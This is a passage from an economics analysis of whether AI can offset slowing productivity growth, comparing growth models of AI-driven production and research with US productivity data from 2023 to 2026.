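The task-based formula already allows for unaffected work, because it multiplies the saving on coding by coding's share of costs, not by the cost of all software development. The results therefore don't imply that every task-based forecast is too high by the ratio of commits to releases. A forecaster who multiplied the 30 percent gain in releases by the cost of coding alone would count the bottleneck twice. The results are a stronger objection to forecasts that apply the saving from a trial to whole jobs, because most jobs include work that the trial didn't test.

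More releases may not mean more value either. Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The marketplaces don't cover software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, and counting releases misses any improvement within each release. The evidence that the gains shrink before reaching users is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they shrink.

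### How much of the shortfall AI would offset

Each value in the table is a ten-year gain from AI divided by the shortfall on one of the paths without AI, so a value of 1 means that AI offsets the shortfall exactly. The shortfall ranges from 0.5 to 1.3 log points after ten years and from 2.7 to 6.5 log points after 25. The calculation assumes that the gain arrives in full and that AI then adds nothing more.

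| Ten-year TFP gain, log points | Linear, after 10 years | Linear, after 25 | Research grows 1%, after 10 | Research grows 1%, after 25 | Constant research, after 10 | Constant research, after 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Acemoglu) | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 (Penn Wharton) | 3.2 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 2.5 (*Miracle or Myth?*, low end) | 5.3 | 0.93 | 2.8 | 0.54 | 1.9 | 0.39 |
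| 6.8 (Aghion and Bunel) | 14.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Over ten years, every estimate except Acemoglu's is large enough to offset the shortfall on all three paths. Over 25 years, only Aghion and Bunel's estimate is large enough to do so. Acemoglu's gain offsets the shortfall on the linear path for about 12 years and Penn Wharton's for about 18, after which TFP falls below the exponential path and the gap keeps widening.

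This happens because AI produces a one-time rise in the level of TFP, while the shortfall keeps growing. Aghion and Bunel say that the boost to growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. On the linear path, their estimate would raise TFP growth to about 1.6 percent a year for a decade, and growth would then drop to 0.9 percent. The economy would be better off than if TFP had grown 1 percent a year throughout, but people would experience the second decade as a slowdown, much as Americans did after 2004.

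The assumption that AI adds nothing after ten years is pessimistic. Penn Wharton expects the gain from AI to reach nearly 3 percent by 2055, which implies roughly 2.6 percent in 2050. That would offset almost all of the shortfall on the linear path, but only 40 percent of the shortfall if research is constant. In Penn Wharton's projection, AI's yearly contribution peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. To hold TFP growth at 1 percent in the 25th year, AI would have to add 0.2 points that year on the linear path, 0.3 if research grows 1 percent a year, and 0.4 if research is constant.

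AI could keep adding that much for a long time if it continued to take over more work. Cognitive occupations account for 62 percent of American employment. Under the assumptions of Korinek and colleagues, TFP would be about 2.6 times as high if AI did all of that work at no cost, a gain many times larger than any of the shortfalls. Even a small part of that gain would offset the shortfalls for 25 years, provided the gains continued after the first decade.

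## AI's contribution through research

AI could also raise TFP by speeding up research, which would address the cause of the slowdown. The gains would be small at first, because more research raises the growth rate of TFP, and the effect on its level accumulates over years. But the gains could continue for decades if AI kept adding to research.

### How much research AI would have to supply

If β is 3.1 and λ is 1, research input has to grow 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growing 1 percent a year. If human research grows 1 percent a year, AI has to supply the other 2.1 percentage points. Over 25 years this compounds to a factor of e^(0.021 × 25) = 1.69, so the economy would need 69 percent more effective research than people would do alone.

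| Growth of human research, % a year | Growth AI must add, % a year | Extra research needed after 10 years, % | After 25 years, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (recent US rate) | 1.0 | 11 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 23 | 69 |
| 0.33 (constant share of GDP) | 2.8 | 32 | 100 |
| 0 | 3.1 | 36 | 117 |

These figures measure research by its contribution, in units of today's human researchers, so a million copies of an AI model might add very little if they repeat each other's work.

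The table shows how much AI would have to add to research input to keep TFP on the exponential path every year. AI could add less and still match the path in year 25 if it did so early. If it raised research input by 33 percent tomorrow and then added nothing more, TFP would stay above the path until the two met in year 25, but growth would by then be down to 0.79 percent and still falling. If the whole 69 percent arrived only in year 25, TFP would be 4.6 log points below the path that year, the same shortfall as without AI.

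How much of researchers' work would AI have to take over? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most research that L people can produce when AI does a share α of the tasks at negligible cost:

maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula describes research at AI companies, but the same logic applies to other research. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and AI has to take over 23 percent of the tasks to raise research by 69 percent, since 1 / 0.77² is about 1.69. Part of that gain comes from researchers moving to the remaining tasks, so if they can't move, AI has to take over 41 percent of the tasks to produce the same gain.

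Taking over a quarter of researchers' tasks by 2050 seems a modest requirement, given how much programming AI already does. But the formula assumes AI does these tasks as well as people and almost for free, so the real share would have to be higher.

### Larger research budgets

Korinek and colleagues find a much smaller effect by 2030, mainly because AI helps research only indirectly in their model. Research uses ordinary output and takes the same share of GDP with or without AI, so if AI raises GDP by 5 percent, it also raises the research budget by 5 percent.

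They write the growth of ideas as g = ν · R^λ · A^(−2.86), where A is the stock of ideas, measured by how much it raises workers' productivity. Taking logs and subtracting the economy without AI from the economy with it gives

Δ ln g = λ · Δ ln R − 2.86 · Δ ln A, with Δ ln R = Δ ln Y

where Δ is the gap between the two economies. The first term is the gain from a larger research budget. The second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

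In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 32.4 percent (28 log points) higher than without AI. This adds little to the stock of ideas, because the boost to research multiplies a growth rate of only 1.67 percent a year and mostly arrives in the last year or two. The stock of ideas grows 2.02 percent in the year to 2030 instead of 1.67 percent. Over the whole period, the extra growth produces 0.61 percent more ideas, compared with 0.20 percent in the substantial scenario and 0.07 percent in the modest one. Multiplying by labour's 60 percent share of income gives about 0.4 percent more TFP in the extreme scenario, out of a total gain of 13.4 percent.

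More of the gain would come later. If the research budget stayed 28 log points higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 28 / 2.86, or about 10 percent, higher. Their equations imply that keeping the 2030 boost for another 25 years would raise TFP by a little over 4 log points in the extreme scenario and 1.2 in the substantial one. The gain in the extreme scenario is close to the shortfall when human research grows 1 percent a year.

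In this model, however, AI is unlikely to offset the slowdown through research. To add 2.1 percent a year to research, AI would have to add 2.1 percent a year to GDP, roughly doubling GDP growth. An AI that powerful would already have offset the shortfall several times over through production.

Korinek and colleagues call their estimate "likely a lower bound", with good reason. They assume research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, including physical work that AI doesn't affect, although researchers probably spend more of their time on cognitive tasks than the average worker does. New ideas also don't improve AI in the model. The scenarios fix AI's progress in advance, so any help AI gives to its own development is already part of the assumed savings per task. The scenarios also end in 2030, before most of the benefits of extra research would arrive.

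### A more productive knowledge industry

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, expect a much larger effect because they apply AI directly to the part of the economy that produces knowledge. They distinguish technologies with many uses, such as steam power, from technologies that help people innovate, such as hybrid corn, which was a method of breeding better corn for particular places. They argue that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, belongs in both categories, whereas steam power and hybrid corn each belonged in only one.

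Their model has an upstream sector, which produces software, research, designs and other business knowledge, and a downstream sector, which uses this knowledge to make everything else. AI raises labour productivity in two ways:

- The production effect is the extra TFP growth upstream multiplied by that sector's share of the economy. If the sector is 12 percent of GDP and AI adds 5 percentage points a year to its TFP growth, the effect is 0.6 points a year.
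- The use effect comes from downstream firms having more knowledge capital per worker, weighted by that capital's share of income.

The sector's size is the main reason to expect AI to matter sooner than earlier technologies did. Steam engines took about a hundred years to reach 4 percent of British GDP. Software production and delivery is already about 4 percent of GDP in some economies, and knowledge production as a whole is 10 to 15 percent.

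Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. At the usual ratio of TFP growth to labour productivity growth, the American figure corresponds to roughly 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. Over 25 years that would total 15 log points, more than twice the shortfall that would result if human research stopped growing.

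It is less clear that the boost would last that long. The estimate relies on recent trends in investment in software and other knowledge, and falling research productivity should affect the upstream sector most. To sustain the boost, AI would have to keep raising the sector's productivity faster than that decline lowers it. The estimate also overlaps with the task-based estimates of AI's effect on production, because a firm that cuts costs with AI software is using knowledge capital. Adding the two would count some of the gain twice.

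### Better machines and weak links

Ideas can also raise productivity by improving machines, which then take over more work. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process in a January 2026 draft. In their model, ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply. The extra output funds more research, which leads to more ideas. Research uses the same output as everything else, so automation makes research cheaper too.

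Growth in income per person speeds up from 1.4 percent a year in 2020 to 1.8 percent in 2040 and 2.4 percent in 2060. Income per person is 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would be if growth stayed at 1.4 percent. The path is nearly the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or can never do 3 percent of them.

The acceleration is slow because the tasks that people still do are "weak links" that limit output. Software, for example, accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent, given an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

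The gain of 4 percent by 2040 leaves out part of AI's contribution. Jones and Tonetti measure it against constant growth, so it includes only what automation adds after fully offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But they don't separate AI from other automation, and they assume that the population grows 1 percent a year, well above official projections for the American labour force. AI's own share of the offset could therefore be much smaller.

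Whether growth accelerates depends on how much further research an idea makes possible. In their model, a 1 percent increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. A 1 percent increase in ideas eventually raises output by about 4.2 percent: 0.5 through more productive workers and 3.7 through better machines, including the extra capital that higher output pays for. Multiplying the two gives

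Φ = (1/3) × 4.2 = 1.4

Research spending is a fixed share of output, so each 1 percent increase in research leads to a further 1.4 percent increase in research. Growth accelerates whenever this number is above 1. The same calculation for Korinek and colleagues gives 1 / 2.86, or 0.35, because 1 percent more ideas raises output by only 1 percent, so each round of gains is much smaller than the last.

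The difference is also clear when research gets a direct boost. Jones and Tonetti consider a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity from AI, on top of the automation already in their model. After 20 years, income per person is 22 percent higher than under constant growth, compared with 4 percent without the boost. For Korinek and colleagues, a slightly larger boost raises the stock of ideas by at most 10 percent, and that takes decades.

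The estimate of 1.4 is fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, and they warn that their numbers are "very preliminary". Their minimum estimate is that machines improve about 6 percentage points a year faster than people. Halving the measured rate of automation lowers this to 1.2 points. If 1.2 were the true figure and nothing else in the model changed, Φ would be about 0.5, and growth would not accelerate without limit.

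### Can automated research overcome diminishing returns?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, could run more AI researchers, which could then design better chips and better AI. A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself within one sector could become self-sustaining when it also speeds up research in the others.

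In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) summarise the result that growth can accelerate without limit even when bottlenecks remain, provided that automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's formula suggests why this can be consistent with the idea of weak links. With σ at 0.5, the most research that people and AI can do together is L / (1 − α)². Each time the share of tasks left to people, 1 − α, halves, the maximum quadruples. The maximum can therefore keep rising without AI ever taking over the last task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking.

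The human share would have to shrink by only about 1 percent a year to offset the slowdown exactly, since that raises the maximum by about 2.1 percent. Explosive growth requires progress to make further progress easier, which is a much stronger condition.

Tadepalli estimates whether AI research meets that condition when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. To meet it, every doubling of cumulative research must more than double the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. It must also more than double the maximum amount of research possible given the tasks people still do, which depends on AI's capability. Both are necessary because human tasks limit research if only efficiency improves, and a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

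Tadepalli estimates AI capability using tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the leading models, that length has doubled every four to seven months.

| Condition | Doublings per doubling of research | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
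| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only slightly above. Acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in every input. The most important unknown is the rate of efficiency progress. Acceleration never sustains itself when that rate is in the lowest fifth of its simulated range, but does so 85 percent of the time when it is in the highest fifth.

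The calculation leaves out the computing power that AI companies need for experiments, which could slow progress even if AI did all the thinking. It also covers only AI software, a small part of the economy. Better AI would raise TFP only when firms used it or when it led to discoveries in other fields. The conditions under which acceleration would sustain itself are even less certain for the wider economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating them, in a model with economic feedback loops, to future work.

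### If the research workforce grew fivefold every year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches the most dramatic result by assuming that AI can do almost all of the thinking involved in research. It defines "parity" as the point at which AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, and forecasts that AI will reach parity within two decades.

If AI matched human research effort, total effort would double. That alone would more than offset the slowdown for a long time, since an exact offset requires 69 percent more effort after 25 years. If research effort doubled today and AI added nothing further, TFP would rise by about 33 log points over 25 years, compared with 25 on the exponential path.

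The paper projects that growth will continue far beyond that point. It estimates that the number of AI researchers the world could run is growing about 25-fold a year, tenfold from lower running costs and 2.5-fold from more chips. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after parity, a total increase of about ten-million-fold.

Compressing a century of progress into a decade takes far less than that. The paper uses λ = 0.75, which allows for duplicated work, and β = 2.4. Its path without AI has research growing 4 percent a year and TFP growing 1.25 percent. The calculation has three steps:

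1. To make progress ten times faster immediately, research has to increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5.
2. To keep progress at that speed, research then has to grow 40 percent a year instead of 4, which is a factor of 1.4^10, or 29, over the decade.
3. Together these come to a factor of about 620.

The conservative scenario far exceeds this, and TFP rises about 50-fold in ten years. At the old rate, that increase would take more than 300 years.

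This result assumes that doubling the number of AI systems doubles the amount of research. Tadepalli objects that if numbers could make up for ability, enough first-year computer science students could outperform one of the world's best AI researchers. The paper also considers a less favourable case, in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much research would then produce TFP growth of 19.6 percent a year, slightly more than ten times the rate in that example. But this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the paper accepts that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear once that is included.

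### Experiments, trials and equipment

The need for physical experiments is the main reason to doubt that more thinking would produce proportionally more discoveries. Researchers still have to grow crops, build prototypes and wait to see whether patients recover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers several replies. Fields that rely on theory or simulation could advance quickly even if others stalled. AI could also plan experiments much more carefully, get more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Later, robots could carry out more of the physical work.

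The point about uneven progress is weaker for TFP than for technology in the paper's broad sense. Rapid advances in mathematics and theoretical economics might count as a century of intellectual progress, but TFP weights improvements by their share of the economy. If food, housing and medical care improved slowly, the Baumol effect would hold TFP growth back. The point about better experiments is more convincing, though better experiments wouldn't remove the delay in, say, finding out whether a drug is safe after five years.

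These bottlenecks are a much stronger objection to explosive growth than to a simple offset. Suppose half of research spending goes on physical work that AI can't improve, and AI does everything else for free. With σ at 0.5, research output doubles if the amount of physical work stays the same, and quadruples if laboratories spend all their savings on more physical work. Both are far short of a 620-fold increase. But if AI has to add 2.1 percent a year to research, a doubling is enough for 33 years and a quadrupling for 66.

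The offset fails if physical work is a stricter limit. If nothing can substitute for experiments and their number can't increase, even unlimited thinking adds nothing. Fields such as drug development may be closer to this case than software is, so assuming a single elasticity for all research is crude.

| Work | How AI adds to research | Main limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Higher GDP pays for larger budgets | Ideas don't improve AI | At most 0.6% more ideas by 2030 |
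| Bontadini and colleagues | Knowledge production becomes more efficient | Size of the knowledge sector | Up to 1 point a year of US labour productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti | Better machines take over tasks in production and research | Tasks people still do | Income 4% above constant growth by 2040, 19% by 2060 |
| Davidson and co-authors | Research sectors speed each other up | Speed of automation | Growth can accelerate without limit |
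| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | AI researchers multiply after parity | Duplicated work and harder ideas | More than 300 years of progress in a decade |

Falling research productivity explains little of this disagreement, since most of these models use similar values from Bloom and colleagues. Korinek and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* all imply that research must grow about three times as fast as technology. They differ mainly on how much of research AI can do and whether the resulting ideas lead to still more research.

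### What AI has achieved in research so far

AI already does more than the routine parts of research. Bazzichi and colleagues describe scientists using it to formulate new theories and solve long-unsolved problems. AI systems have also found new mathematical proofs.

But a proof doesn't raise TFP by itself. Someone has to find a use for it, and firms have to adopt the resulting product or method. Even a proof that a faster method exists may save very little computation. Suppose AI proved that a computer could solve some problem about a list of n numbers in n^1.999 steps instead of n². That might answer an important theoretical question, but for a billion numbers it would save only about 2 percent of the steps.

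Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof without a laboratory, so an AI system can make many attempts and find out which ones work. In most industrial research, feedback is slower and more expensive. And mathematics is a small part of research. If it made up 1 percent of research costs and σ were 0.5, unlimited free proofs would raise total research output by only 1 or 2 percent.

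Biology is more closely tied to the economy, and the evidence there is mixed. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. A study by Hill and Stein, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that basic research then increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. Other studies reviewed by Bazzichi and colleagues find that AI helps drug discovery most when the drugs are moderately novel, and in companies that know enough about the field to reject its false leads. So expert judgement is still a bottleneck, and the gains may be smallest for the most original work.

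Counts of scientific papers suggest a much larger effect. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Hao and co-authors on papers published between 1980 and 2025, which found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. If a quarter of scientists used AI and each really did three times as much research, total research would be 50 percent higher, and the idea production function would imply an immediate rise in TFP growth from 1 to 1.5 percent. That estimate is probably far too high, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and AI may help scientists write papers more than it helps them make discoveries.

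The same study found that the range of topics scientists worked on narrowed by 4.6 percent. AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers with similar tools may crowd into the same areas and duplicate each other's work. This duplication would lower λ in the idea production function, so AI would have to supply more research for the same gain in TFP.

AI may also lead companies to aim for smaller advances. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which at first encourages more radical innovation. But AI also helps competitors, so each new product has less time to earn a profit before another replaces it. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the research, companies switch to safer, incremental projects. Knowledge can still grow faster because innovations arrive more often, but in some simulations the advances shrink so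 much that growth slows.

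## Whether AI's effect can be seen in productivity data so far

Generative AI has been in wide use since late 2022, so there are now several years of data in which its effect might appear. To estimate that effect, an economist starts with measured TFP growth, removes whatever came from working existing staff and machines harder, and subtracts the growth that would have happened without AI:

AI's effect = measured TFP growth − growth in utilisation − TFP growth without AI

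The result also includes everything else that pushed TFP off its trend, such as tariffs or changes in immigration.

### The utilisation adjustment

Measured TFP rises when busy firms work their existing staff and machines harder, but statisticians don't observe that extra effort directly. The San Francisco Fed estimates it from hours per worker, using a method that Basu, Fernald and Kimball published in 2006. A firm that needs more output quickly tends to lengthen shifts, push its staff harder and run its machines longer at the same time, so recorded hours help indicate changes in effort and machine use. The estimate can be wrong if hours rise for another reason, such as employers being reluctant to hire. The quarterly version also omits corrections for imperfect competition and for the movement of workers and capital between firms.

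### The figures for 2023 to 2026

Adjusting for utilisation currently makes a large difference. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent while utilisation-adjusted TFP grew 0.07 percent, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck.

The San Francisco Fed's data show that labour productivity grew 2.0 percent and TFP grew 1.1 percent in the year to the second quarter. Utilisation rose 1.5 percent, so utilisation-adjusted TFP fell 0.4 percent. Labour productivity then grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier.

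The fall in adjusted TFP is not good evidence that technology got worse. The series grew at an annual rate of 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at a rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and technology doesn't go from improving to getting worse that quickly. Averages over longer periods are more informative. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026) uses the San Francisco Fed's data to compare growth since early 2023 with earlier periods.

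| Period | Labour productivity growth, % a year | Utilisation-adjusted TFP growth, % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 | Li |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Li |
| 2023 Q1–2026 Q2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | Li |
| Year to 2026 Q1 | 2.5 | 0.07 | CSIS |
| Year to 2026 Q2 | 2.0 | −0.4 | San Francisco Fed |

Labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2022, but adjusted TFP growth has risen by only 0.2 points. More capital per worker and higher utilisation together contributed 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. Sytsma also finds that capital accounts for the largest part of the pickup, adding about 0.9 points a year after 2022, compared with 0.3 in the 2010s.

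Some of that capital is in data centres, so AI may have raised labour productivity by more than it raised TFP. But capital per hour has also risen because hours worked have grown slowly. Luck calculates that capital input has grown more slowly than it did in 2013–2019, which makes it harder to attribute most of the gain to an investment boom.

### Which industries account for the pickup

If AI were behind the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most, but the evidence that it did is weak. Census surveys show the highest adoption in professional services, information, finance and education. Li finds that only professional services contributed noticeably more to overall growth in 2024–2025 than before the pandemic. The Kansas City Fed found faster productivity growth in industries with higher adoption, but adoption explained only a small share of the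 overall acceleration.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li, because the two studies cover different periods and an industry's contribution to total productivity growth also depends on its size.

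Luck tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2020 and 2021 did predict the cuts in hours. Luck concludes that firms have been shedding surplus staff, which raises output per hour only until the surplus is gone.

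This is a plausible account of 2022 and 2023, but it is less convincing for later years because it requires firms to still be working off a surplus from 2021. The detailed industry productivity data also end in 2024, before AI agents were widely used. The results are therefore evidence against a large effect from early generative AI, but they provide little evidence about 2026.

### Brynjolfsson's reading and the bet with Gordon

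The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible in productivity data. The US government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at a rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter (Fortune, 2026). That much output with so few extra workers implied a surge in productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade.

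The official figures published later were lower. Productivity grew 2.1 percent on an annual average and 2.5 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the release reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The annual average is 0.7 points above 1.4 percent, whereas the earlier figure was 1.3 points above it.

The revision to employment did persuade others. Imas (2026) had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in individual tasks were not yet showing up in the national statistics, but he changed his mind in March. However, the revision lowered hours worked rather than raising output, and the new figure for hours may be too low. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give BLS but omit them from the unemployment insurance records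 that BLS later uses to correct those counts. The correction could therefore remove people who are still working and make productivity look too high.

Brynjolfsson also has a bet on this decade's productivity growth with Robert Gordon, an economist known for his pessimism about growth. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a geekway newsletter by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners, quotes the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if labour productivity in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that it had grown only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s (BLS data now show 1.5 percent for 2007–2019).

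Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity grew 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. If that quarter's figures hold, he wins as long as growth averages more than about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

A win for Brynjolfsson wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The bet is on labour productivity, so extra capital and higher utilisation would also help him win. Nearly three of the ten years had passed before ChatGPT came out, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Daniel Rock, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on the subject, expects him to win but thinks the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s.

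Bontadini and colleagues likewise find that AI is "already materially affecting" official productivity measures. They attribute half of recent labour productivity growth of about 2 percent to software and software research. That category is broader than AI, and much of it would have existed without AI, so the half share is closer to an upper limit on AI's contribution than an estimate of it.

### The productivity J-curve

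Weak TFP growth could also be an early sign that AI will raise productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a new general-purpose technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity falls at first because national accounts mostly don't treat retraining and reorganisation as investment, so they count the hours spent on them as labour but don't count the result as output.

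Suppose firms divert 0.2 percent of the economy's output to this kind of work in the first year, 0.4 percent in the second, and so on until the share reaches 1 percent in the fifth year and stays there. Each year's work raises output in every later year by a fifth of what it cost. In year five, firms divert 1 percent of output and earn back 0.4 percent from the earlier years' work, so measured TFP is 0.6 percent lower than it would otherwise be. It recovers fully in year eight and then keeps rising. From that point the statistics overstate TFP growth, because they count returns on past investment as technological progress.

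In the first year of this example, the hidden investment lowers measured TFP growth by 0.2 points, twice the effect that CBO expects AI to have. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, sees something similar in companies today. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026), he says that some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have no extra output yet. He adds that most firms have not adopted AI on a large scale, and perhaps a tenth have made large gains.

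The J-curve fits almost any data, since its proponents can attribute weak TFP to ongoing investment and strong TFP to that investment paying off. Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is now moving into the "harvest phase", but adjusted TFP has fallen since he wrote that. Economists would need a separate measure of how much firms spend on reorganising around AI to test the idea properly.

### Subtracting two different trends

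The estimate of AI's effect depends on the growth path assumed without AI, even over a few years. In the BLS data, total factor productivity (TFP) rose about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2023. An exponential curve through those two points grows 1.2 percent a year. A straight line through them rises each year by 1.5 / 75, or 0.02 times the 1948 level, which by 2023 is a growth rate of 0.02 / 2.5, or 0.8 percent.

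The table subtracts each rate from three measures of recent growth. The last column instead uses the 2005–2022 average of 0.5 percent. A forecaster who believed in exponential growth but thought the rate had fallen permanently might choose this average.

| Measured TFP growth, % a year | Implied AI effect, exponential since 1948 | Implied AI effect, linear since 1948 | Implied AI effect, 2005–2022 average |
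|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (2023 Q1–2026 Q2, adjusted) | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 1.1 (year to 2026 Q2, unadjusted) | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| −0.4 (year to 2026 Q2, adjusted) | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.9 |

Switching the no-AI path from exponential to linear raises the estimate of AI's effect by 0.4 percentage points a year, four times CBO's AI term. With the longest of the three measures, the estimate runs from −0.5 to +0.2, so the data don't show whether AI's effect was positive. The negative estimates more likely reflect a no-AI path that is too high, hidden investment or noise than a real drag from AI.

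The shape of the path matters here only because it changes the estimate of how fast TFP was growing when generative AI arrived. If both paths had started from 1 percent growth in early 2023, they would be only 0.05 log points apart by mid-2026. (Telling a line from a curve by their shape alone takes decades.)

### Why a tenth of a point doesn't show

Even if everyone agreed on the path without AI, the data would be too noisy to reveal an effect of 0.1 percentage points a year. Annual TFP growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so its average over N independent years has a standard error of 1.2 / √N, which is 0.7 points after three years. An effect of 0.1 points would be twice the standard error only after (2 × 1.2 / 0.1)², or 576, years. If a better adjustment for utilisation halved the noise, it would still take 144 years.

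Those figures apply if a good or bad year shifts the level of TFP permanently. If TFP instead fluctuates around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 percent, an effect of 0.1 percentage points a year would take 20 years to add up to two standard deviations, which is still much longer than generative AI has existed.

Revisions to productivity data can be larger than an effect this small. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of labour productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, mainly because it revised its data on hours worked. Its first estimate of growth in the year to the third quarter, published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than the revised one.

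A large effect would be easier to see. From 2024 to 2030, two standard deviations of accumulated noise come to about 6 log points. The 13.4 percent gain in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would clearly exceed that, but the 3.1 percent gain in their middle scenario would not.

Changes in the trend are also hard to recognise while they are happening. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent probability of a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. Adjusted TFP has since fallen for two quarters, which has probably lowered the second figure. The model gave similarly mixed signals with data only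 up to 1997, although the computer boom was well under way by then.

Some economists therefore estimate AI's effect from how much people use it and how much time it saves them. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* uses this method to put the effect at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over the past year, and calls the result "almost certainly too generous". Furman's guess is about half a point in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. These figures don't depend on an assumption about how productivity would have grown without AI, but they also don't show that the time saved has led to extra output.
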